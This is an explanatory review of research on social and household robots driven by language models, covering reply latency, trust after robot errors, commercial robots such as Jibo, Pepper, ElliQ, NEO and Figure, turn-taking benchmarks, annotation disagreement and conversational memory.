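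Delay matters even more when a model controls a body directly. In tests by Berman and colleagues, models that set a legged robot's joints produced a command every few seconds, while real-time control would have required about 83 commands a second. The researchers paused the simulation while the model computed its next command, but an interaction with a person can't be paused this way.

A slower reply might be worth it if larger models made conversation noticeably better. *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (Volf and Frederiksen, 2026) compared three versions of the Qwen3-VL model, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Nineteen people aged 18 to 58 talked with each version for two minutes, in random order. The "robot" was an animated face on a laptop that blinked, smiled and followed the person with its gaze. Participants rated each conversation on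 a seven-point scale and afterwards ranked the three versions.

Participants showed no significant overall preference for the largest model in intelligence, naturalness, enjoyment or humour. In a separate speed test, the largest model took 2.3 seconds to generate a reply, the smallest 2.0 and the middle one 2.7, so slow replies are unlikely to have hidden a large advantage in quality.

Two correlations were statistically significant. How often people used AI was related to where they ranked the largest model for intelligence (r = −0.62). Volf and Frederiksen suggest that experienced users may notice differences that others miss. People who ranked the largest model high for humour also tended to rank it high for enjoyment (r = 0.54). These were exploratory results from 19 people, so either could be a coincidence.

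The study is only weak evidence that model size does not matter. With so few participants, it could reliably detect only large differences. Each version also had its own face colour for all participants, and people may have reacted to the colours. More importantly, the models had instructions to be friendly and funny and to keep most replies under two sentences. Two minutes of small talk under those instructions gives a more capable model few chances to do anything that a smaller one could not. Volf and Frederiksen expect that longer or memory-dependent conversations might favour the larger model.

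### When an expressive robot makes a mistake

Robots that run on current models will make social mistakes, so it matters how people respond to them. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied this with the humanoid robot Pepper. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with it. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening, and for the other half it stayed still. A hidden operator ran the robot from a script, so no language model was involved.

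In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each session had three rounds. Every round began with four minutes of chat about subjects such as music or superpowers. The participant then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one he had not picked. Next he ranked five paintings and could revise his ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. Pepper made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic.

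Pepper's mistakes reduced its influence by more than half. A score for how far the men changed their decisions to match its advice fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Participants also reported much less trust in the robot after the mistakes, whether it was expressive or motionless.

Brain activity differed between the two groups. Participants wore a forehead sensor that tracks oxygen levels in the front of the brain, which rise and fall with activity. When the expressive Pepper made mistakes, activity increased in two regions, one that responds to broken expectations and one that people use to work out what others intend. The motionless Pepper's mistakes did not produce this pattern.

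Salivary levels of oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, rose during the errors. In the expressive group, men with higher levels trusted the robot less. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, members of the same team (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) conclude that people treated the lively robot's mistakes as bad behaviour and the still robot's as a malfunction.

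That title is stronger than the evidence. Topoglu and colleagues found that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The evidence for an extra penalty for expressiveness comes mainly from exploratory analyses linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and decisions, with about 25 men in each group. The errors also came last in the main procedure, so some of the change could reflect two hours of sitting opposite a robot. The researchers varied the order to check this and found limited support for the original result. All the participants were young men, and a different robot or a more varied group might give different results.

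The main finding, that social errors damage trust, is much firmer. It is compatible with the earlier experiment in which people liked a faulty NAO better than a flawless one, because Mirnig and colleagues asked how much people liked the robot, while the Drexel team measured whether they trusted it and took its advice. A robot's mistakes can make people like it more and also make them less willing to follow its suggestions. For a robot helping someone in their bedroom, trust probably matters more than likability.

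Doubts about adding social behaviour to robots predate language models. In *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015), a robot taught children about prime numbers. The children improved significantly when the robot only followed a good tutoring strategy, but not when it also behaved socially and adapted to the child.

This result counts against the assumption that a more social robot is automatically a better teacher. It does not prove that the sociable behaviour did harm, since a real but smaller improvement could also miss significance. The extra behaviour may have distracted the children from the numbers. A skilled human tutor often stays quiet while a child is thinking and looks up when the child gets stuck. Social competence includes this kind of restraint, which a robot may lack even if it smiles, nods and offers encouragement more often.

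### What a first meeting leaves out

These experiments are hard to combine into one estimate of how far robots have come. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies in which an LLM was a working part of a robot, or of a realistic simulated one, and people interacted with it or evaluated it. The review found that the research was largely exploratory and that set-ups, methods and measures differed widely. Evaluations increasingly combine how well the robot did its task with how people felt about it. The search ended in July 2025, so the review does not cover findings from more recent models.

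The studies of Sophia, Pepper and the laptop face fit that description. One used a five-point scale, another used a seven-point scale, and the third mainly counted changed decisions and asked about trust. None included a human partner under the same conditions. Butter-Bench and SHREC did include people, so they show the distance to human performance more clearly, even though their models are older.

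Wang and colleagues list Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden operator controls the robot, among the field's typical methods. These studies let researchers give every participant the same mistake at the same point, but they reveal little about the mistakes a robot makes by itself. Pepper interrupted people because its script included the interruptions, whereas an autonomous robot might interrupt because it misheard a pause, fail to notice, and do it again a minute later. Heron and Lau (2026) point out in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that researchers rarely study how trust forms when a robot is fully autonomous. They ran an in-person pilot with a social robot that had no hidden operator and no scripted way of recovering from misunderstandings.

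Most of the encounters were also very short. The laptop face had two minutes with each participant, and even Pepper had only an afternoon. The researchers reset Sophia to the same starting state before each conversation and excluded anyone who had seen it before. This is a sound way to compare versions of a system, but it doesn't test whether the memory that improved the ratings would work from one week to the next, and it means the raters had only just met the robot.

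A first meeting can make a robot seem better than it would over time, because repeated jokes and forgotten names don't show up yet. It can also make the robot seem worse, because people might later get used to a five-second pause or learn which requests the robot understands, and the robot might learn when a particular person prefers to be left alone. Short experiments cannot show which effect is larger. They also leave little time to repair the relationship after a mistake. Ayaz and colleagues want to test whether an apology can restore trust, but in their main procedure the robot's bad behaviour came in the last round.

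The stakes were also low. Following Pepper's bad advice about a desert island had no consequences, and getting the butter late was only a minor nuisance. Nobody in these experiments depended on the robot for anything they needed.

SHREC comes closest to everyday life, since some of its videos show Jibo robots in people's own homes and dormitory rooms. But the benchmark cuts those videos into short segments, so a model judging whether Jibo said the wrong thing has no access to what the owner told the robot days earlier.

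## How have robots fared among people outside the laboratory?

Companies have sold social robots to households, shops and care homes for more than a decade. The people who used these robots followed no script, and many saw the same robot repeatedly. Their experience can show some of what short experiments miss, although much of the record comes from the companies.

### Jibo, Pepper and Moxie

Cynthia Breazeal, who defined the first four classes of social robot, also founded the company that made Jibo. In its 2014 crowdfunding campaign, the company promised a family robot that would recognise each member of the household, take photographs, tell stories to children and pass on reminders. Several thousand people ordered one, expecting it in late 2015, but they had to wait until autumn 2017, when the price was $899. By then Amazon and Google were selling smart speakers that could do more for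 a fraction of that price. The company dismissed most of its staff in 2018 and sold its assets. In early 2019, Jibo robots played a message telling their owners that the servers would soon shut down.

The Japanese group SoftBank presented Pepper in 2014 as a robot that could read people's emotions. The first 1,000 sold out within a minute in June 2015. Pepper cost 198,000 yen (about $1,600), but monthly fees brought the three-year total to more than a million yen. SoftBank stopped production in 2020 for lack of demand, after making about 27,000 Peppers.

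Researchers from Heriot-Watt University put a robot to work in an Edinburgh supermarket for a BBC programme broadcast in 2018. It struggled to understand customers over the background noise, and it directed people who wanted beer to "the alcohol section". When it offered food samples, it attracted about two customers every 15 minutes, while human staff attracted about twelve. The shop stopped using it after a week.

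Moxie was a small robot meant to help children aged about five to ten practise social and emotional skills. Embodied launched it in 2020 for about $1,500 and later cut the price to $799. Embodied closed in December 2024 after an investor withdrew from a funding round. Moxie's conversation ran on remote servers, so the robots would stop working. Embodied wrote a letter to help parents explain this to their children, and released software that let technically minded owners run the robot from their own computers.

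All three products failed commercially, but for different reasons:

| Robot | Social ability | Usefulness and price | Business model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo | Charming, with limited conversation | Did less than a much cheaper speaker | Needed company servers and new investment |
| Pepper | Mostly single exchanges, and poor hearing in noise | Did few jobs better than staff or a screen | Charged high monthly fees |
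| Moxie | Could hold open-ended conversations | Served one purpose, for a few years of childhood | Needed company servers and new investment |

Moxie's shutdown is poor evidence about its social ability, because the robot would have stopped working when the money ran out whether it delighted children or bored them. Pepper's week in the supermarket is better evidence, since there was a human baseline and the robot did badly at understanding people. Jibo's failure is harder to interpret. A speaker was more useful and cheaper, but people do pay for good company, and some might have paid $899 for a robot that provided it.

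### When the novelty wears off

Sales figures don't show how long people kept using their robots. A new robot attracts attention partly because it is new, and researchers call this temporary boost in interest the novelty effect. *Interactive Robots as Social Partners and Peer Tutors for Children* (Kanda, Hirano and colleagues, 2004) describes the effect in a trial that placed two English-speaking robots in a Japanese primary school for 18 days. Children crowded round the robots in the first week, but most had lost interest by the second.

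De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017) placed 70 autonomous robots in people's homes for six months and asked those who stopped using them why. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, they concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to appeal to people at first, but has to do something relevant to their lives for them to keep using it. A two-minute chat with a robot mainly tests its initial appeal.

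Interest does not always fade that fast. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD using a long-term, in-home social robot* (2018), Scassellati and colleagues had 12 autistic children play games with a Jibo and a parent or carer for half an hour a day over 30 days. The children became better at sharing attention with adults, even without the robot there. The study had no control group and lasted only a month, but it suggests that Jibo could hold a child's interest when it had a clear purpose and an adult took part. Jibo's makers had sold it as a general companion, which gave owners no particular reason to switch it on.

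### Companions for older people

ElliQ is a tabletop companion for older people who live alone. It has a lamp-like head next to a tablet screen, and it starts conversations without waiting for a command. Fortune (2023) reported that its maker, Intuition Robotics, charged individuals $250 plus $30 a month and had contracts with a few state and local governments. Hundreds of older people had helped design and test it.

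Public contracts avoid part of the problem that made Jibo fail, because users don't have to pay for the robot. They also bring robots to people who would probably never have ordered one. The director of New York's Office for the Aging, one of the agencies that give ElliQ away, says its average client is a low-income woman of 83 with four to ten chronic conditions.

The New York office announced in 2023 that its programme, with more than 800 robots, had brought a "95% reduction in loneliness". It also reported that people interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week. Those usage figures are impressive for a product that people had owned for months, and they count against the idea that people eventually abandon every social robot. The claim about loneliness is much weaker because it relies on users' own reports, without a control group, and people who accept a talking robot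 into their homes are probably more open to its company than those who refuse.

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) reports a controlled trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities. Some had sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, some had the same seal switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Paro improved mood and agitation on some measures compared with usual care. But it did better than the switched-off seal only at engaging people, who looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the comfort therefore seems to have come from holding a soft toy. Without the switched-off seal for comparison, the researchers could easily have credited all of the comfort to the robot's responses.

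*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 41 care-robot studies that found improvements in depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. The review mixed several kinds of robot, so it cannot show whether a humanoid could safely give personal care.

The robots older people have are limited. *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), an article in The Conversation by two Cardiff University researchers, describes the situation in Britain. West Berkshire Council has tried robotic pets in its care homes, and a scheme in south-west England offers people who may be waiting for a human befriender an app where they can talk to AI characters. None of these systems can wash or dress anyone, or help them up after a fall. Technology is currently best at monitoring and prompting, such as detecting a fall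 and alerting someone, or suggesting a phone call to a friend.

A prompt of that kind may be more useful than it sounds. The Cardiff researchers point out that loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships are insufficient, so a device that gets someone out of the house to see a friend may help more than one designed to be a friend. Prompting also requires far less social competence. ElliQ's usage figures don't separate these two kinds of help, since a chat about the weather and a reminder to call one's sister each count as an interaction.

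### NEO and its operators

NEO is mainly for housework. 1X gave it a soft body and kept its weight to 30 kg, about half that of its competitors, so that it would be safer around children and pets. According to The Robot Report, the company promised that NEO would be able to open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from the first day. If NEO can't do a chore on its own, the owner can book a time for a 1X employee to take control.

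Journalists who tried NEO saw it do little by itself. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with the robot, and Компьютерра reports that a remote operator controlled it as it put forks in the dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and took water from the fridge. When the hosts of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* tried NEO, it failed to pick an object up from the floor and had trouble keeping its balance, and a person finished the tasks.

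NEO's software has changed since Stern's 2025 test, but it is still hard to tell how much of the work a customer's robot would do alone. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes the first robots as partly teleoperated, while Salvador reports that 1X promises "basic autonomy" with remote help for harder jobs. According to OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, the company had not specified which functions would work fully autonomously. An intervention rate, or how often a person must step in, would show this, and 1X could calculate one from its own records.

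Customers have also had little time to form a view of NEO. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X planned its first private deliveries by the end of the year, so NEO has no record of long-term use yet to compare with ElliQ's.

The operators affect the social side of living with the robot as well as the chores. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, has said that early buyers must accept that employees will see them and their homes through the robot's cameras. The company's safeguards include a ring of light on the robot's head that shows when someone is connected, rooms that the robot may not enter, and software that blurs people in the picture. Blurring protects privacy, but it may hide the facial expressions an operator would need to see to respond well. Guests whom NEO lets in may also want to know who is looking at them.

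### Figure's test in 30 homes

The best evidence that humanoids can cope with unfamiliar homes comes from Figure, a Californian competitor of 1X. Its founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there without any new training. The robots ran on a model called Helix 2.5.

The robots had to fold towels, put toys away and make a bed. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) describes Figure's rules and results in detail. The company collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test objects out of the training data. But the robots had learned each chore elsewhere, and each chore used a separate version of the model.

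A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. Depending on the task, it had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or spread the duvet and place it and both pillows at the head of the bed. Trials had time limits, such as three minutes per towel. If a person had to intervene for safety, the trial ended as a failure.

Figure also ran the same trials with a model that had learned the chores but had not first trained on Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour.

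| Chore | Without Index | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Putting toys away | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The comparison is a strength of the test because it shows that general experience of human behaviour transferred to homes the robots had never entered. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) adds that Figure's previous model needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate with half as much task-specific data and none from the test homes.

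The strict pass rule also makes the robots look clumsier than they were. If each item were an independent attempt, a 62% chance of folding all four towels would mean about 89% for each towel, and a 40% chance of clearing all fourteen toys would mean about 94% for each toy. But if one toy is left on the stairs, the owner may not care much that the other thirteen were cleared.

Figure AI's competitors were unimpressed. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) quotes Tony Zhao, head of the rival company Sunday Robotics, who argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His company had reported success in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, though each attempt involved a single garment. The article also describes the 30 homes as still looking like well-lit show flats. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in the demonstration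 video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

Liu Shaoshan, who directs a centre for embodied intelligence in Shenzhen and has no product in the contest, gave a more measured view in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* (*居家机器人，何时进家门？*, 2026). Liu said that the result showed progress in generalisation, but that it had not yet been independently verified and the reliability fell well short of commercial use.

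Figure's test measured housework, not social interaction. The pass rules didn't require a robot to understand people, and it could have scored 100% without speaking. People appear in the video mainly to scatter the toys and hand over the basket. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes homes as shared spaces in which a robot must watch what others are doing and react in real time. In that demonstration, two of the company's robots tidied a bedroom together in under two minutes. Both ran the same model, which probably made it easier for them to work together than it would be for a robot to work around a child who still wants the toys.

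Progress on chores has nevertheless surprised at least one expert, the roboticist Benjie Holson. In 2025 he devised a series of household challenges for humanoids, and robots beat them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Better housework could also help social robots by giving people a lasting reason to use them, which Jibo did not.

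### Reading the companies' figures

Figure published its failures, which makes its test more informative than most company material. Videos are a more common kind of evidence, but they often omit the most important fact, which is whether the robot was acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from robot makers for a statement that it was. Three videos, all from Figure, included one. Another was partly labelled, five gave no indication, and one from 1X was not checked because it had no captions. Viewers of an unlabelled video can't tell whether someone was steering the robot.

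The research group Epoch AI assesses robots by stricter criteria. It excludes scripted and teleoperated routines and considers success rates, speed compared with a person, cost, and whether the skill transfers to new places and objects. Under these criteria, Figure's test would carry considerable weight and Stern's day with NEO almost none.

Shipment figures are also easy to misread. Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate cited by the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working. Buyers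 wanted most of the others for entertainment.

Entertainment robots meet people, but only briefly. A robot in a theme park meets new visitors every few minutes, so its novelty has no time to wear off. Factory robots work for longer but interact with people less. Salvador describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 parts over about 1,250 hours. That is far more working time than in any experiment with Pepper or Sophia, but BMW put up extra barriers and partitions, which limited the robot's contact with people.

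### A year with a humanoid

Emily Genatowski, a historian and doctoral student at the University of Vienna, has shared her flat for a year with a humanoid robot called Tova. Tova is a Unitree G1, a Chinese model with cameras, microphones, a laser scanner and its own LLM. Alvy (2026) summarises Genatowski's talk about the experience in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*.

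Tova detects obstacles, but it gestures as it talks, and over the year it broke cups, vases and all of Genatowski's wine glasses. Gestures are usually an advantage for robots in laboratory studies, where breakable objects are kept out of reach. When Genatowski tried to add the robot to her home insurance, the insurer thought the call was a prank.

Genatowski had difficulties with other people that she could not have foreseen from a laboratory study. Participants in an experiment have agreed to meet a robot, but a household's guests and neighbours have not. Some friends wanted the robot, Tova, at their parties, and others did not want it anywhere near them. Genatowski learned to keep it away from schools, churches and homes with small children. A considerate housemate would notice who was uncomfortable and leave the room, but Genatowski made these judgments for Tova.

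Strangers' reactions to Tova varied widely. One mother encouraged her children to talk to it and ask what they should study if they wanted to work with robots. The next day, an elderly man tried to pull its arm off while pretending to give it a firm handshake. Many people were disappointed that Tova was not as clever as the robots in films, much as Pepper's long-term users had been. Tova fared better in a friend's new café, where it helped fairly well with simple tasks.

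Crowds cause trouble for other robots too. At a technology fair in Wuzhen in November 2026, a *People's Daily* reporter found that a robot dog that can find lost objects could not demonstrate this properly because so many people were walking about, and that another robot responded late or not at all. Their makers had chosen to show both robots to the public. People at a family gathering also walk in front of the cameras and talk over one another, though there are fewer of them.

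Genatowski's year is a case report about one robot and one eager owner, who chose which stories to tell in a talk for a general audience. It can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The Recursive's *What really happens when you live with a humanoid robot* introduces her as the founder of a start-up that deals with insurance and liability for robots, which gives her a commercial reason to dwell on the breakages and the baffled insurer. She has no such reason to report that Tova did well in the café, or that some of her friends would rather it stayed at home.

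## Which parts of social interaction remain hard, and why?

Ordinary engineering could probably fix some of Tova's faults, such as waving its arms near wine glasses. A larger language model alone would not remove the causes of other problems. Robots still have trouble with timing, situations that people interpret differently, learning from conversation, remembering a relationship, and touching someone frail.

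### Knowing when to speak

People in conversation typically leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, but they need more than 600 to plan and begin an utterance, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). *Breathing for answering* cites experiments in which people took 600 to 1,200 milliseconds to start naming a picture and about 1,500 to start a simple sentence describing one. Listeners therefore have to plan their reply while the other person is still talking. They also have to predict when that person will finish rather than wait for silence, because even a rehearsed syllable takes at least 210 milliseconds to produce. *Prediction of Turn-Ends Based on Anticipation of Upcoming Words* suggests that they make this prediction by anticipating the next words. For example, someone who hears "I'll just get my" can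 guess that the sentence is nearly over.

In *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) show that the 200-millisecond average leaves out much of how people time their turns. They recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors. In 64% of the changes of speaker, the second person started before the first had finished. With interruptions excluded, the median start came 151 milliseconds before the end of the previous turn. When there was a gap between turns, its median length was 380 milliseconds, shorter than the median pause of 510 milliseconds within a turn, so silence is a poor sign that someone has finished.

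Voice assistants have mostly relied on silence to tell when a user has finished speaking. OpenAI's earlier systems used a small model called a turn detector, and the language model could start only after the detector decided that the user was done (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*). Deciding too early cut the user off, and deciding too late made the reply feel sluggish. Jiang and colleagues measured both problems in two OpenAI detectors. The first, which uses silence alone, caught 96% of the real ends of turns but also reacted to 53% of the pauses within turns. The second, which also considers the words, reacted to only 2% of the pauses but caught just 30% of the ends.

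The best of the 14 systems tested continuously predicts who will be speaking in the next moments. It detected 85% of turn endings, typically 368 milliseconds after the speaker finished, but also mistook 6% of pauses for endings. No system could respond as early as people do without often making that mistake.

People read meaning into a slow reply. *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue* notes that a marked delay suggests disagreement or refusal. If the woman in the bedroom asks whether she was too hard on her son, and the robot takes five seconds to answer, as Sophia did on average, she may take the delay to mean yes.

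The most promising remedy is a full-duplex model, which listens while it speaks and so needs no separate turn detector. These models have improved quickly. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a full-duplex model and compares it with results published in 2025. When the user turned to speak to someone else, OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime responded to the remark in 91% of cases, and the new model did so in 8%. But the new model also responded to only 42% of real interruptions, against 78% for GPT-4o Realtime, so it may ignore remarks to other people partly because it responds less to speech in general.

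Commercial systems have advanced too. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* presents a model that takes in and produces speech in 200-millisecond steps. It began replying after 0.4 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0. It also scored 78 out of 100 for coping with interruptions, listeners' noises, side conversations and background speech, while its rivals scored between 39 and 54. OpenAI released its own full-duplex model, GPT-Live, in July 2026. Its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a similar test. Both companies let the fast model keep talking while a slower one works on difficult questions in the background, which makes it easier to reply both quickly and well.

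Those are the companies' own figures. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems from several developers with the same recorded speech in August and September 2026. In one test, a system had to stay quiet through a 1.5-second silence inserted into the middle of the user's sentence. In another, it had to start its reply between 0.05 seconds before the user finished and 2.5 seconds after. In the third, it had to answer a new request when the user interrupted.

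| System | Waited through the pause | Replied on time | Answered the interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 77% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| PersonaPlex (open, 2026) | 75% | 18% | 93% |
| Freeze-Omni (open, 2024) | 50% | 97% | 73% |
| Moshi (open, 2024) | 29% | 4% | 36% |
| Chain of separate speech and language models | 0% | 100% | 23% |

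Internet delay is much of the reason GPT-Live seems patient as well as prompt. Its server reports its own clock, so He and colleagues could subtract a delay of about 1.5 seconds. With the delay removed, the model spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses and often began replying before the user had finished, and its overall timing score fell from 86% to 56%. A robot with a faster connection to the same model might interrupt more often. Delay may also have improved the results of the other commercial systems, which don't report such a clock. The test was strict, since even a sympathetic "mhm" during a pause counted as a failure.

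A robot that watches as well as listens must constantly decide when to speak. A separate benchmark with the same name, *InteractionBench* (2026), tests this with video. A system built for real-time interaction spoke in 90% of the videos in which it should have stayed silent throughout. Systems that reasoned for longer showed more restraint but needed about 30 seconds for each decision. Good timing in one language may not carry over to another, since *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) found that models behaved differently in English and Japanese.

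### Situations without one right answer

Suppose the woman's daughter arrives and says, "You've been moving the furniture again, I see." One observer might hear affection and another a reproach. Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024) argue in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* that such ambiguity is inherent in social life. Unlike the position of a chair, rapport and tension depend on how people perceive them. One theory measures rapport by combining mutual attention, positivity and coordination, but people have to judge each of these too. The mother, the daughter and an outsider watching a recording may all interpret the remark differently.

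The usual way of training models hides such disagreement. Several annotators label each recording, and researchers merge their answers by majority vote or averaging. Under a majority vote, a recording gets the label "reproach" whether three of the five annotators heard one or all five did. A model trained on these labels learns to give confident answers on recordings that divided the annotators. If the test labels are made the same way, the model could get a perfect score with answers that two in five annotators disagreed with.

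Careful definitions help people agree on what speech is doing in a conversation, but they don't settle every case. Jiang and colleagues had three people label each stretch of speech, using 17 narrow categories that were later merged into seven. Agreement was high, at 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but about 14% of the labelled events did not get a majority for both the label and its timing. The annotators disagreed mostly about what a sound was doing rather than when it occurred, such as whether a "yeah" was a sign of listening or an attempt to take over. More events were disputed in casual chats and arguments than in lessons and stories. The benchmark leaves these disputed events out of its scoring, so systems may do worse in real conversation than on the benchmark.

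Broader judgments are less consistent. People often disagreed with the original labels for Jibo's behaviour, so a model that matched those labels far better than people did might have learned more about the annotators' habits than about good behaviour.

One remedy is to keep every annotator's answer and train the model to predict the spread, for example that 60% of people would hear a reproach. Jiang and colleagues released their individual labels partly for this purpose. Mathur and colleagues also suggest replacing fixed labels with descriptions in ordinary language, such as "she is teasing, but her mother looks hurt". These methods could teach a robot when to be unsure, though not which reading is right. It could then choose a response that suits either reading, which might mean not mentioning the furniture.

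### Learning from conversation

A model that writes software can run its program, check whether the tests pass and try again thousands of times. A robot learning to comfort people has to talk to them, and those conversations can't be sped up. According to Chen and colleagues, Moshi's developers trained it on 7 million hours of recorded audio. To collect that much through conversation, about 2,400 robots would have to talk for eight hours a day for a year.

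Recorded speech is plentiful, but a model learning about overlaps and interruptions needs separate recordings of each speaker. The largest collection of conversations in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, a set of American telephone calls, has only about 1,960 hours.

Recordings also can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. When a speaker pauses and the listener waits, the recording doesn't show how the speaker would have reacted to an interruption. OpenAI met a version of this problem when it tested GPT-Live. Uberti and Malkani describe how the company fed the audio from some real ChatGPT conversations to the new model while users heard only the old one. This worked well for finding delays and breakdowns, but it couldn't show how users would have reacted to the new model's replies, because they never heard them.

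Recordings of people talking to each other don't necessarily show what people want from a machine. For example, someone who lets a friend finish their sentences might not want a robot to do it. *DuplexGen* (2026) argues that models trained only on such recordings may pick up the general rhythms of conversation without learning what people expect in a particular setting.

It is also hard to decide what to reward. Mathur and colleagues point out that social feedback is often brief and rare, such as a raised eyebrow, and that its meaning depends on culture and context. People won't rate every remark a robot makes, and they may not know what it is trying to achieve. Training a robot to be liked could also teach it to make mistakes, since participants liked the faulty NAO better than the flawless one.

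Automatic judges are unreliable too, even for simple behaviour. He and colleagues tested whether systems would whisper when asked. They cite evidence that language models barely agree with people about non-verbal cues, so they used an acoustic formula instead. The formula classified a reply in a normal voice as a whisper because the reply consisted mostly of hissing sounds, and they had to correct the result by hand. Judging automatically whether a whisper was comforting would be much harder.

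Timing, at least, may need less data than developers assumed. Chen and colleagues took an existing speech-understanding model, left its weights unchanged, and trained small additions equal to about 0.3% of its size. Training took roughly 30 hours on one Nvidia chip. They created many of the examples of overlapping speech by moving the user's next question into the model's answer. In recorded conversations, their system started talking during 27% of pauses, compared with 98% for Moshi and 48% for the best of the other open models.

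Its answers were less impressive. After an interruption, their relevance averaged 2.7 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for PersonaPlex. It completed 26% of the spoken tasks from He and colleagues, compared with 70% for GPT-Realtime. Both papers come from AveraLabs, so the model's makers also helped write one of its tests.

*DuplexGen* addresses the mismatch between human conversations and conversations with machines. It generates artificial dialogues and uses people's judgments about whether the machine should speak or wait at particular points. This is cheaper than staging whole conversations, though the people judging the dialogues don't take part in them.

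Actual use could eventually supply far more data. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. If companies find a way to learn from these conversations, the shortage of speech data could end quickly. A robot also needs to learn from faces, bodies and rooms, and recordings of robots handling objects are even scarcer. Robots in homes could collect all of this, but people would lose some privacy. Wang and colleagues cite a warning from an analysis of 250 papers that using language models in social robots increases the risk of leaking personal data.

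### Remembering a relationship

Mathur and colleagues list shared social memory among the field's open questions. If a woman quarrels with her son and asks a robot not to mention the subject at dinner, the robot would need to remember her request weeks later and know whether the two had made up. She would also need some idea of what it remembers, or she would have to explain everything again. Their review of research up to 2023 found that most work dealt with short interactions and relatively little covered days or years.

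Current systems do fairly well within a single conversation. In a study by He and colleagues, each system had ten spoken conversations of 22 to 24 turns, each about an everyday task such as shopping or planning a road trip. The conversations included questions that depended on what had been said earlier. Gemini Live answered 88% of these questions acceptably, GPT-Live 85% and GPT-Realtime 67%, although many of GPT-Realtime's failures were failures to reply at all.

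The most worrying results came from questions about things the user had never said, such as which shop to go to when the user hadn't named one. Across all seven systems, including the weak open ones, only 40% of the answers to these questions were acceptable. A robot that invents a conversation about someone's late husband could upset that person far more than one that forgets his name.

Longer conversations create a different problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount at once. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened version of the conversation, and this copy then takes over without an audible break. This keeps a long call going, but shortening leaves something out, and it may not be clear at the time what will matter later. For example, a passing mention of a hospital appointment could seem trivial until the day arrives.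 Thinking Machines also names very long sessions as a limitation of its model.

ChatGPT's voice mode can draw on memory from outside the current conversation, so it already has some continuity across weeks. But OpenAI measured how natural GPT-Live feels using comparisons that lasted only five to ten minutes, which is too short to show whether that memory makes it a better companion.

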